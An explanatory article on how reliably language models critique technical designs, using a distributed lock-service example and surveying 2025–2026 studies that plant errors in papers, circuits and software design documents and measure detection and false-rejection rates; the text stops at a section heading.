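# Using language models to critique technical designs, and how reliable such review is

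## What counts as a reliable review of a technical design?

A technical design describes something people mean to build or do, precisely enough that the description can be shown to be wrong. Examples include software architectures, circuits, network protocols, research plans, and safety arguments, which explain why a system will not cause a stated harm. Engineers and scientists have long shown designs to colleagues before spending money on them. Many now also ask a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, what is wrong with a design. For example, *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), a study at Fujitsu, sorts the review of software design documents into 11 perspectives and identifies which of them a general-purpose model could take over from people. It then tests GPT models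 on finding inconsistencies between documents of the sort the company uses.

One good or bad review cannot show whether a reviewer is reliable. Testing that requires designs whose faults are already known, and some agreement on what to count.

### A design with a known fault

Suppose several programs on different machines need to change the same file in shared storage. If two of them read the file, alter it and write it back at about the same time, one set of changes is lost. To prevent this, the designer adds a lock service. A program must get the lock before it reads or changes the file, and only one program can hold the lock at a time. A program that crashed while holding the lock would block the others forever, so the service grants the lock as a lease that expires after 30 seconds.

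This design is broken, though it sounds reasonable. Client A obtains a lease and then stops running for 40 seconds. The lease runs out at 30 seconds, and client B obtains a new one, reads the file and writes its change. At 40 seconds, A resumes with no sign that any time has passed and overwrites B's change with its own version, as if it still held the lock.

The distributed-systems researcher Martin Kleppmann (2016) described this fault in a blog post on distributed locking and noted that the database HBase once had it. Programs can pause for many reasons, including garbage collection, in which the language runtime halts a program to reclaim memory, usually for an instant but occasionally for minutes. Having A check the time just before it writes does not fix the fault, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The fault can also occur without a pause, because the network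 can delay A's write request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

The usual fix is to give each lease a number, called a fencing token, that is higher than the last. In Kleppmann's example, A's lease has number 33 and B's has 34. Each client sends its number with every write, and the storage rejects any write whose number is lower than one it has already accepted, so A's late write fails. The fix therefore depends partly on the storage, which has to record and compare the numbers. The documentation for Hazelcast, a data platform, describes the same sequence of events and fix.

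Kleppmann's post attacked the Redlock algorithm, which produced no such numbers. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, replied the next day under his pen name, antirez (2016). Kleppmann granted that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions.

### What people ask for, and of whom

Someone who submits the lock service to a model may want an overall verdict on whether the design is sound. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models' verdicts on hardware code. Each model received a specification and one circuit module, and had to answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", with a confidence and a short reason. Others want a list of findings, each a single criticism of one aspect of the work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) asked models for up to five findings per scientific paper, each with quoted evidence. In everyday use,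 the request often turns into a conversation, in which the designer answers the criticism and the model has to maintain or withdraw it. Conversations are the hardest to score because the designer's replies change the model's input.

A model may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it calls the lock service unsound because a 30-second lease is too short, it has missed the real fault, which a longer lease would make rarer but not remove. Mahmud checked for this by comparing the models' reasons with the actual bugs. The twelve models cited the real defect in 94% of their correct "buggy" verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of them, labelled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty and explained the fault correctly in only 41%.

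Informal review by a model takes the least effort of the four kinds of scrutiny a designer might choose. Someone submits the design with a request, and the model responds in minutes, often after only reading the design. In expert peer review, specialists in the field read the design and write down their objections. In formal verification, an engineer writes the design as a mathematical model, along with a specification that states precisely what the system must do. For the lock service, one requirement might be that no client may write after its lease has run out. A computer then checks a proof that the model meets the specification. Structured red-teaming is an organised attempt to make the design fail, with a set scope, assigned adversaries and a standard of evidence. A red team working on the lock service might be allowed to pause programs and delay messages, and might have to produce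 a corrupted file before claiming success.

### Detection, false rejection, precision and threshold

Suppose 100 designs are submitted for review, of which 20 have one fault each and 80 have none. The table gives invented results for four reviewers. For simplicity, each reviewer makes at most one objection per design, and an objection to a faulty design is always about its real fault.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs objected to (of 20) | Sound designs objected to (of 80) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Precision | Right verdicts (of 100) |
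|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | 18 | 24 | 90% | 30% | 43% | 74 |
| Slow to object | 12 | 5 | 60% | 6% | 71% | 87 |
| Objects to everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, which for the quick objector is 18 of 20. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer judges faulty, here 24 of 80. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are correct, here 18 of 42, and it drops further when fewer of the submitted designs are faulty.

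The detection rate alone is a poor measure of reliability, because the reviewer that objects to everything has a perfect one. Counting right verdicts is no better, because the reviewer that approves everything gets 80 right without finding a single fault, while the quick objector gets only 74.

The quick and the slow objector look like reviewers of different skill. In fact they differ almost entirely in threshold, which is how readily a reviewer objects. Signal detection theory separates this from sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty work from sound work. As *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) recounts, Green and Swets set the theory out in 1966 and Swets later extended it to diagnostic systems of many kinds. The usual measure of sensitivity is

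d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the quick objector this gives 1.28 + 0.52, and for the slow one 0.25 + 1.53, so about 1.8 for both. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who applied the theory to models that check other models' restaurant recommendations, make the practical point: a reviewer's accuracy can change because it sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious, and a single accuracy score cannot show which.

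A small change in the request can greatly change how readily a model finds fault. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short Python programs, some correct and some faulty, met their stated requirements. When GPT-4o, by then an old model, had only to answer yes or no, it accepted 3.7% of the faulty programs in one collection and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it rejected 74.1% of the correct programs. It accepted none of the faulty ones, so a test that used only faulty programs would have shown an improvement.

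Published figures can also be hard to compare because "false-positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics, it is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use it for the share of a reviewer's objections that are clearly wrong, counted on papers to which they had added no errors. The quick objector in the table has a false-positive rate of 30% in the first sense and 57% in the second (24 wrong objections out of 42).

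The second kind of rate can get worse even when the reviewer makes fewer false objections. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false objections to machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but also cut its total objections from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. The term "false-positive rate" can also mislead. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the "positive" case, so their false-positive rate is the share of faulty programs that a model accepts, and they count rejections of correct code as "false negatives".

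### Three ways of measuring a reviewer

The first method is to plant known errors in a document and count how many the reviewer finds. Zubeldia and colleagues took 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, kept the original of each and made three altered copies. Each copy contained errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, with severities from subtle to blatant. A panel of three models from different companies then decided which errors each review had caught. Deleting the numbering rule from the repaired lock service would be a similar test.

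A tester who plants errors in a document knows what there is to find, so they can calculate the detection rate directly. That rate depends heavily on which errors they plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to start again because the first set was so easy that it didn't show differences between models. For some errors in the harder set, Litvak deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

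No one can say how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make, or whether they come in the same proportions. Mahmud tested part of this on 42 hardware designs, each of which had one version with a real bug written by a code-generating model and another with an artificial bug made by a single small change. Twelve models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504, so on these designs the artificial bugs overstated how reliably the models caught real ones.

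Planting errors also does little to measure precision. In Litvak's test, one configuration of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors. The original papers also had uncatalogued faults, so the remaining comments could have been right or wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues partly addressed this problem by judging the objections to their unaltered copies. Their test still leaves out novelty, significance and missing controls, which have no clear answer key.

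Matched pairs include a version that should pass, which a single document with planted faults lacks. Mahmud assembled 114 pairs of hardware modules. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, but one passes a simulation test and the other fails it. The reviewer sees one module at a time, so missed faults and false rejections are measured on the same specifications, and a difference between the two rates cannot be due to one set being harder than the other.

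The results are only as reliable as the answer key. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found that in six of them the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs. A key can also label a flawed design sound, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If the repaired lock service were used as the sound design in a pair, the label would be wrong, because A's late write still gets through if it arrives before B has written anything. A reviewer who noticed this would be marked down for a false rejection.

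The method also requires designs that are small and exact enough to pass or fail a test. Mahmud's modules range from 6 to 134 lines. Nobody can run a simulation test on a research plan, and few people would certify a whole software architecture as free of faults.

For such work, the remaining option is to have experts rate each finding. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and model reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The raters first decided whether each criticism was correct. They graded the correct ones on three levels of significance, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The share of criticisms rated correct is the reviewer's precision, measured on real work with the faults it already has.

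Kim and colleagues argue against judging the models by whether their verdicts agree with those of human reviewers, although that would have taken far less work, partly because human verdicts are so unstable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same verdict while raising entirely different objections.

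Expert ratings are a less reliable standard than an answer key. When two scientists independently rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. Most of the criticisms were correct, so raters would often agree by chance, and the two statistics that correct for this give very different results. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which the team prefers for such lopsided data, is 0.82. Raters agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time. Their ratings also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they saw only the criticisms that some reviewer had raised. If every reviewer of the lock service had missed the paused client, the raters would have had no criticism about it to rate.

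## How many planted errors do language models find?

Researchers first studied model-written critiques as a way to help people check a model's work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an experiment in which human raters looked for flaws in written answers, sometimes with the help of a model's critiques. With the critiques, they found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, though the largest gain was in minor flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so the gain is real only if those critiques were correct.

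OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out problems in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested it on code in which a language model had made mistakes unprompted. Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid code reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

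Both results come from models that are long out of date, and the 63% preference rate compares the critic with people but doesn't measure what share of the bugs it found. Planted-error tests do measure that share. The tests below date from 2025 and 2026 and all use research papers, so their figures may not hold for a circuit or a software architecture. The best reviewers found between 60% and 81% of the planted errors, but in other tests, on other papers, reviewers found a quarter or fewer.

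### 357 errors in 30 preprints

In the most detailed of these tests, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers from April 2026 and 180 in machine-learning papers from July 2026. They made three altered copies of each paper. Every copy contained one error of each type, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third.

A subtle numerical error changed the upper end of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body of the paper kept 0.34. A clear one changed a running time from 4 minutes to 6 but kept the claim of a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, which was no longer correct. A blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies studied from 14 to 140 in the abstract. One mathematical error turned a sum into a product, and one citation error turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. "General" errors ranged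 from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the body.

Twelve reviewers read the papers. Eight of them were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, each counted twice because it was run with two prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was a structured prompt, which lists in detail what to check and how. Claude Code is an agent that can take several steps and run programs. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, the team's own system, which combines several models with tools. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that six of the twelve found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

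| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3 / 13.3 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5, structured prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
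| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 4.4 | 1.1 / 1.7 |

With 15 papers per field, the totals are uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 points either way for the stronger reviewers, and the figures for single error types are less certain. The differences between models are far larger. Given the same sentence and papers, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found almost nothing, even in machine-learning papers.

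Citation errors were the hardest type for nearly every reviewer in the table. A model given only the paper cannot look up the cited work and has to rely on what it learned in training. With structured prompts, the three models together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the errors, and it judged that someone who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 in machine learning without opening the cited paper, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference explains about a quarter of the gap between the fields. They attribute the rest to the models' greater familiarity with machine-learning papers, although a different model planted the errors in each field, which may also have contributed.

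Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones. Given the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and all of the blatant ones. The general errors didn't follow this pattern. In machine-learning papers, the nine reviewers with more than negligible scores found on average 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were slips that a proofreader would catch, such as typos and repeated words. The clear ones included a mention of "preliminary checks" that the paper never reports, which a reviewer can notice only by searching the paper for them.

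Most reviewers made few false objections to the unaltered papers. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues counted less than 9% of the objections as clearly false for every reviewer except two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In machine learning, the share was below 10% for six of the other nine reviewers and 11.5% to 22.7% for the remaining three, which were the models with structured prompts.

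Mathematical objections were much less reliable than other objections. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections in both fields. A model can therefore be good at finding planted mathematical errors and still be wrong about most of the equations it questions in a sound paper. It is worth reworking an equation before changing it in response to such an objection.

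These shares are less certain than the detection rates. Three models from different companies judged the general objections, and their verdicts correlated weakly to moderately, at 0.32 to 0.58. A similar panel's verdicts on whether a review had caught a planted error correlated at 0.90 or more. No person checked the verdicts on false objections. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical objections, so Skepthical's low shares of 2.8% and 4.0% may be underestimates.

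### Errors that consist of missing text

Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran eleven configurations of models and commercial tools on the ten altered psychology papers.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
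| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The numbers in the two columns decrease almost together. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found one planted error for about every four comments it made, and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found one for about every seven. Some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may therefore come from different thresholds for making a comment. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, so nobody can separate the effects of threshold and skill here.

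All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, even if the paper could be called incomplete rather than wrong.

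A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing parts of the document. If the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and a table lists 14, the reviewer can spot the mismatch without knowing any astronomy. To find a deletion, the reviewer has to know what else should be there, because every remaining sentence may be true. For example, the lock service's description lacks a rule for rejecting late writes, and nothing in the text indicates that the rule is missing.

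Models have trouble identifying missing text even when they can see the complete version. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asking for the missing lines. A simple conventional program would solve this task perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software on GitHub. The score combined the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing, so a model could not do well by copying out the whole document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, averaged 69.6% with extended reasoning. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

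The models were far better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, at the same rate, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software changes.

Their explanation is that a language model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. Attention is the mechanism by which the model relates each piece of a text to the others. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, without extended reasoning, rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also shows the model exactly where to look.

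The models tested in *AbsenceBench* date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Litvak's reviewers were newer, but their task was harder because they saw only the edited paper and had to work out from their knowledge of psychology papers that something was missing.

### Review systems and faulty reasoning

Several developers now offer review systems, programs that take a paper through a language model in multiple steps. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a single request to the same models. Its main results come from 24 papers in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best combination, GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. With a single request, GPT-5.5 found 59.8%, Claude Opus 4.7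 found 54.3%, and the weakest of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, found 14.7%.

The figure for GPT-5.5 is close to the 60.5% and 63.9% that Zubeldia and colleagues measured with their one-sentence request, and not far below its 66 and 71 out of 100 in psychology. Reviewer3's results were also similar, at 26.5% here and 30 out of 100 in psychology. The three teams chose different papers and errors, so this agreement is good evidence that the totals do not depend on one team's choices.

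The results differ on which types of error are easier to find. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the faulty reasoning, but only 47.3% of small changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a different subscript. In the astrophysics and machine-learning papers, mathematical errors were among the types GPT-5.5 was better at finding. Poorly planted errors may be part of the reason. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, and the doubtful ones were concentrated among changed numbers and empirical claims.

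The public could also use OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, 407 times in favour and 283 against. A model sorted the rejected comments and classed 109 as raising a problem that did not exist and 49 as trivial. There were too few votes to estimate the system's precision, but they show what voters disliked.

Two papers from one laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt report much worse results. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) treat a sound empirical paper as a chain from method to results to conclusions to main claim, where each link supports the next. They had GPT-4o-mini break one link at a time in papers accepted by leading conferences. For example, it changed one paper's claim to outperform certain earlier speech models into a claim to outperform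 all existing models. This produced 391 faulty versions of 133 papers. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

The researchers measured how much each review as a whole differed from the review of the original paper, comparing the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score. They did not check whether a review mentioned the broken link. The faulty versions did not change the reviews significantly more than the harmless versions did for any of the 12 reviewers tested.

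That result may show less than it seems to, because a reviewer could mention the error in one comment out of ten and barely change any of the three measures. Dycke and Gurevych anticipated this and built an artificial reviewer that added one comment about the error and lowered its score. Their method clearly detected the change, but the artificial reviewer always started from a paraphrase of the same review. The real reviewers wrote a new review for each version, and even harmless edits changed much of what they wrote, which makes a single added comment harder to detect statistically.

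*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) later tested automated reviewers on 115 papers from the same collection, each with one planted error, and counted an error as found only if the reviewer's list of weaknesses mentioned it. The paper's own reviewer, also called ProReviewer, is a small agent that keeps a log of claims and open questions as it reads. It found 27% of the errors. The best competitor, running on a much larger open-weight model, found 21%, and one model trained on human reviews found 2%. Automated reviewers can therefore detect some of these errors, though most went unreported. In some cases, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

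Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports that two older open-weight models found a similarly low share, 12.1%, of 145 errors planted in 55 machine-learning submissions. Alharbi had checked that a reader could detect the errors, so undetectable errors do not explain the low rate. With an ordinary review request, neither model noticed any case in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

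### Why some tests find 70% and others 20%

The choice of model could explain most of the gap. Using the same request and the same papers for every model, Zubeldia and colleagues got rates from 12% to 60%, and Nguyen and colleagues got 15% to 60%. Those ranges are about as wide as the gap between the studies, and the low results all come from older, smaller or open-weight models. None of the three papers with low results tested GPT-5.5 or a model of similar strength, so it is not known how many of the Darmstadt errors such a model would find. The companies have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

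The number of planted errors a model reports depends on the prompt and the length of the report as well as on the model's general ability. A structured prompt raised the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, from about 12% to 37% in astrophysics and from 11% to 51% in machine learning. The model evidently could find many errors that it did not report when the prompt was short. Some review systems also keep their reports short by design. Reviewer3, for example, returns a handful of high-priority comments, which limits how many planted errors it can mention.

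The tests also differ in what counts as finding an error. Zubeldia and colleagues counted an error as found if the review identified it anywhere. Fang and colleagues counted it only if it appeared among the weaknesses. Alharbi required the right location and the right description, with quoted evidence. A vague complaint about "overstated claims" might therefore count under one rule but not another.

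Dycke and Gurevych favour a different explanation, that the models lack reasoning ability. They argue that earlier tests gave higher rates because models could catch many of the planted errors from background knowledge alone, as when a model notices a mistake in a standard formula it has seen thousands of times. The citation errors partly support this. But GPT-5.5 found 70.0% of the reasoning errors in OpenAIReview, which is evidence against a general inability to reason, and the Darmstadt tests did not separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the model's strength.

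How testers planted the errors may also affect how many the models find. Zubeldia and colleagues made one edit per error, so a number changed in the abstract still disagreed with the number in the body. Dycke and Gurevych carried each change through the paper, making an average of 2.6 edits per faulty version. Where that removed the contradiction, a reviewer could no longer find the error by comparing two passages.

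### Who plants the errors and who marks the answers

Language models did most of the work in these tests, including the planting and the marking.

| Test | Who planted the errors | Who decided what a review had found | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (astrophysics), Gemini 3.1 Pro (machine learning) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 132 decisions on one paper |
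| Litvak | Litvak, working with Claude | A language model | Some errors and some decisions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a filter | Gemini 3 Flash | 40 planted errors |
| Dycke and Gurevych | GPT-4o-mini | Nobody: they compared whole reviews | 92 faulty versions |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large | Pixtral-Large | The planted errors and 63 decisions |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model asked to invent errors may produce the kind that other models readily notice. If so, detection rates on planted errors overstate how well a model would find the mistakes that matter to experts. A model does not seem to have a special advantage in finding errors it planted itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine-learning papers and found 11% of them when given the one-sentence request. This result does not rule out the broader concern that models in general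 tend to invent and notice the same kinds of errors.

Another difference is that planted errors often contradict the rest of the paper, because the tester changes only a small part of a finished one. An author who has misunderstood a method is likely to misapply it throughout, so no two passages contradict each other. Models may therefore detect natural errors less often, and in Mahmud's hardware designs they did miss real bugs more often than artificial ones.

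Testers also choose the mix of errors. Litvak sampled evenly from a list of 62 kinds of error, and Zubeldia and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of each type. Other proportions could change the total greatly. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 22% of the citation errors, so its total of 60.5% would fall towards 22% in papers with mostly citation errors. Litvak's scores also depend on how hard the errors were, and would have been higher with the first, easier set.

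The marking adds a smaller uncertainty. A member of the Zubeldia team marked the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the human marker rejected, so the panel's detection rate on that paper was 34.8% and the human's 31.1%. The team also checked whether judges favoured reviews by models from their own company, and found no sign of it. Alharbi re-marked 63 decisions and agreed with the model judge on 92.1%. Errors of this size cannot explain why one model finds 12% of the planted errors and another 60%, but they are large enough that Refine.ink's 57 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 60 in the psychology test are effectively the same result.

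## How well do models review engineering and software designs?

Engineers leave much of the context out of design documents because they write for colleagues who already know the customer, the existing system and last month's decisions. Research papers are written for strangers, so they contain most of what a reviewer needs. According to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on models and diagrams, industrial requirements tend to be incomplete, ambiguous and spread over several documents, while most studies give models considerably simpler specifications.

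Much of a design's content is also in tables and drawings, and checking them can require other documents. *DRCY* (2026) describes an agent that reviews circuit-board schematics by comparing their connections with those each component's manufacturer recommends.

Design reviews don't always have an agreed right answer. An architecture can only be judged against a project's needs, and experienced architects disagree about whether it suits them. To test models, researchers have therefore either planted errors in design documents or compared models' scores with engineers' scores.

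### Tables and long documents

Companies in Japan create more than half of their software design documents in Excel. At Fujitsu, 41 of the 47 standard documents for the architectural design phase contain tables, and Fukuda and colleagues found that older GPT models often misread them.

With the help of experienced project managers, they first listed 11 things that a reviewer checks:

- whether the wording is clear
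- whether documents are consistent with each other
- whether the design follows the project's design standards
- whether it follows development standards and regulations
- whether it matches the definitions from earlier stages
- whether it complies with common specifications
- whether it meets the functional requirements
- whether it meets the non-functional requirements, such as speed and security
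- whether the team can build and maintain it
- whether it is consistent across the whole system
- whether the authors have acted on earlier review comments.

They then asked which checks a junior engineer or an outsider could do, and judged that a general-purpose model could do those too. These include checking for ambiguous wording, inconsistencies between documents and departures from earlier definitions, provided a person chooses the documents to compare. They thought checks of feasibility and system-wide consistency would need a model with specialist training. These judgements were about the models of the time, and the team tested only the consistency check.

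That test used five pairs of short documents with two planted errors in each pair, and the models reviewed each pair ten times. In one case, a process had the identifier "execute" in one document and "execution" in the other. When the tables were in comma-separated text, GPT-4o found 53% of the errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo found 25%. When the model first rewrote the tables in Markdown, which marks headings, the rates rose to 96% and 87%. JSON, which attaches a name to each value, worked better than Markdown for documents full of codes and symbols.

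Precision was above 90% with and without the conversion. But every pair of documents contained errors, so the test can't show how often a model would report errors in a consistent pair.

The results were much worse for long documents. GPT-4o found 89% of the errors in documents of 4,000 to 5,000 Japanese characters, 47% at 5,000 to 6,000, and 33% at 6,000 to 7,000. It missed some errors because the conversion lost information, and overlooked others that were still in the converted text. In Fujitsu's automotive trial, nearly 70% of the design documents had more than 5,000 characters. The newest model in the test dates from May 2024, so current models may well handle longer documents.

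### Decisions that never reached the document

A model can read every table correctly and still lack a fact that only the team knows. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much this matters. The title refers to a workflow from Google in which one agent, the elephant, develops a design with a person over a long conversation, and fresh agents, the goldfish, review the document without seeing that conversation.

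Farrag took 47 public software design documents and had a model plant nine defects in each. Another model session wrote a conversation in which the developer and the agent had supposedly agreed on the design. The defects were of three kinds:

- **Omitted decisions.** One document still required the program to log events but no longer said that tests must not write to disk.
- **Conflicts with the conversation.** The developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the document said five minutes.
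- **Visible errors.** The text claimed that the program emits ten events, and the list had twelve.

| Reviewer | Omitted decisions found | Conflicts found | Visible errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, with document and conversation | 94.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus, with document only | 62.4% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Google's five-stage review, with document only | 53.9% | 1.4% | 79.4% |

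Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer could detect without the conversation, so the 0.2% is not evidence about the model. For example, five minutes is a reasonable expiry time, and even a skilled reviewer couldn't know without the conversation that the developer had wanted 60 seconds.

The omitted decisions are more informative, because someone who knows how software teams work can ask how the tests avoid writing to disk even if they don't know that anyone discussed it. The model with only the document found 62.4% of the omitted decisions. Repeating the review would have helped little with the rest, since the model found 79 of the 141 in all three of its runs and 43 in none. When Claude had the conversation, it found those 43 in 110 of 129 attempts.

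Adding the conversation did not make the model noticeably worse at finding visible errors. It still found 92% of the omissions when the conversation was about 10,000 words long. Real conversations are messier than Farrag's scripts, which state each decision once and clearly. People change their minds, and a model might then enforce a decision that the team had dropped.

The Google workflow took about nine minutes per document and found fewer defects than a single review, which took just under two. Farrag ran the workflow without access to the project's code, which its reviewers can normally consult, so it might do better in ordinary use.

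These rates have two major limitations. The single reviews made an average of 23 findings per document, and about 18 of them matched no planted defect. Nobody checked whether those 18 were correct, so the reviews' precision is unknown. Farrag also tested 11 documents containing a real fault that developers had later corrected. Four reviewers, including the three in the table, each flagged between three and five of the 11 faults. That is far below the 88% for visible planted errors, though the sample was small, with one review each, and some of the faults may have been hard for anyone to foresee.

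In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models say so when they lack the information to judge. They gave four small open-weight models recorded design decisions and code excerpts from open-source projects, and asked whether the code followed each decision. The models could also answer that the code was not enough to tell.

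People checked the models' answers on 305 design decisions. Marco-o1, the most accurate model, was right 91% of the time, but it recognised only 69% of the decisions that could not be judged from the code and gave a verdict on the rest. Llama 3.1 recognised 92% of them, but 42% of its "not enough to tell" answers were wrong. Of the 92 decisions that the models misjudged, 39 concerned infrastructure or deployment, which often depend on settings outside the code. These models were far weaker than today's and were checking code against a design, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model reviews a design document. A confident verdict without the necessary facts is still worth watching for in any review.

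### Which faults in the lock service are on the page?

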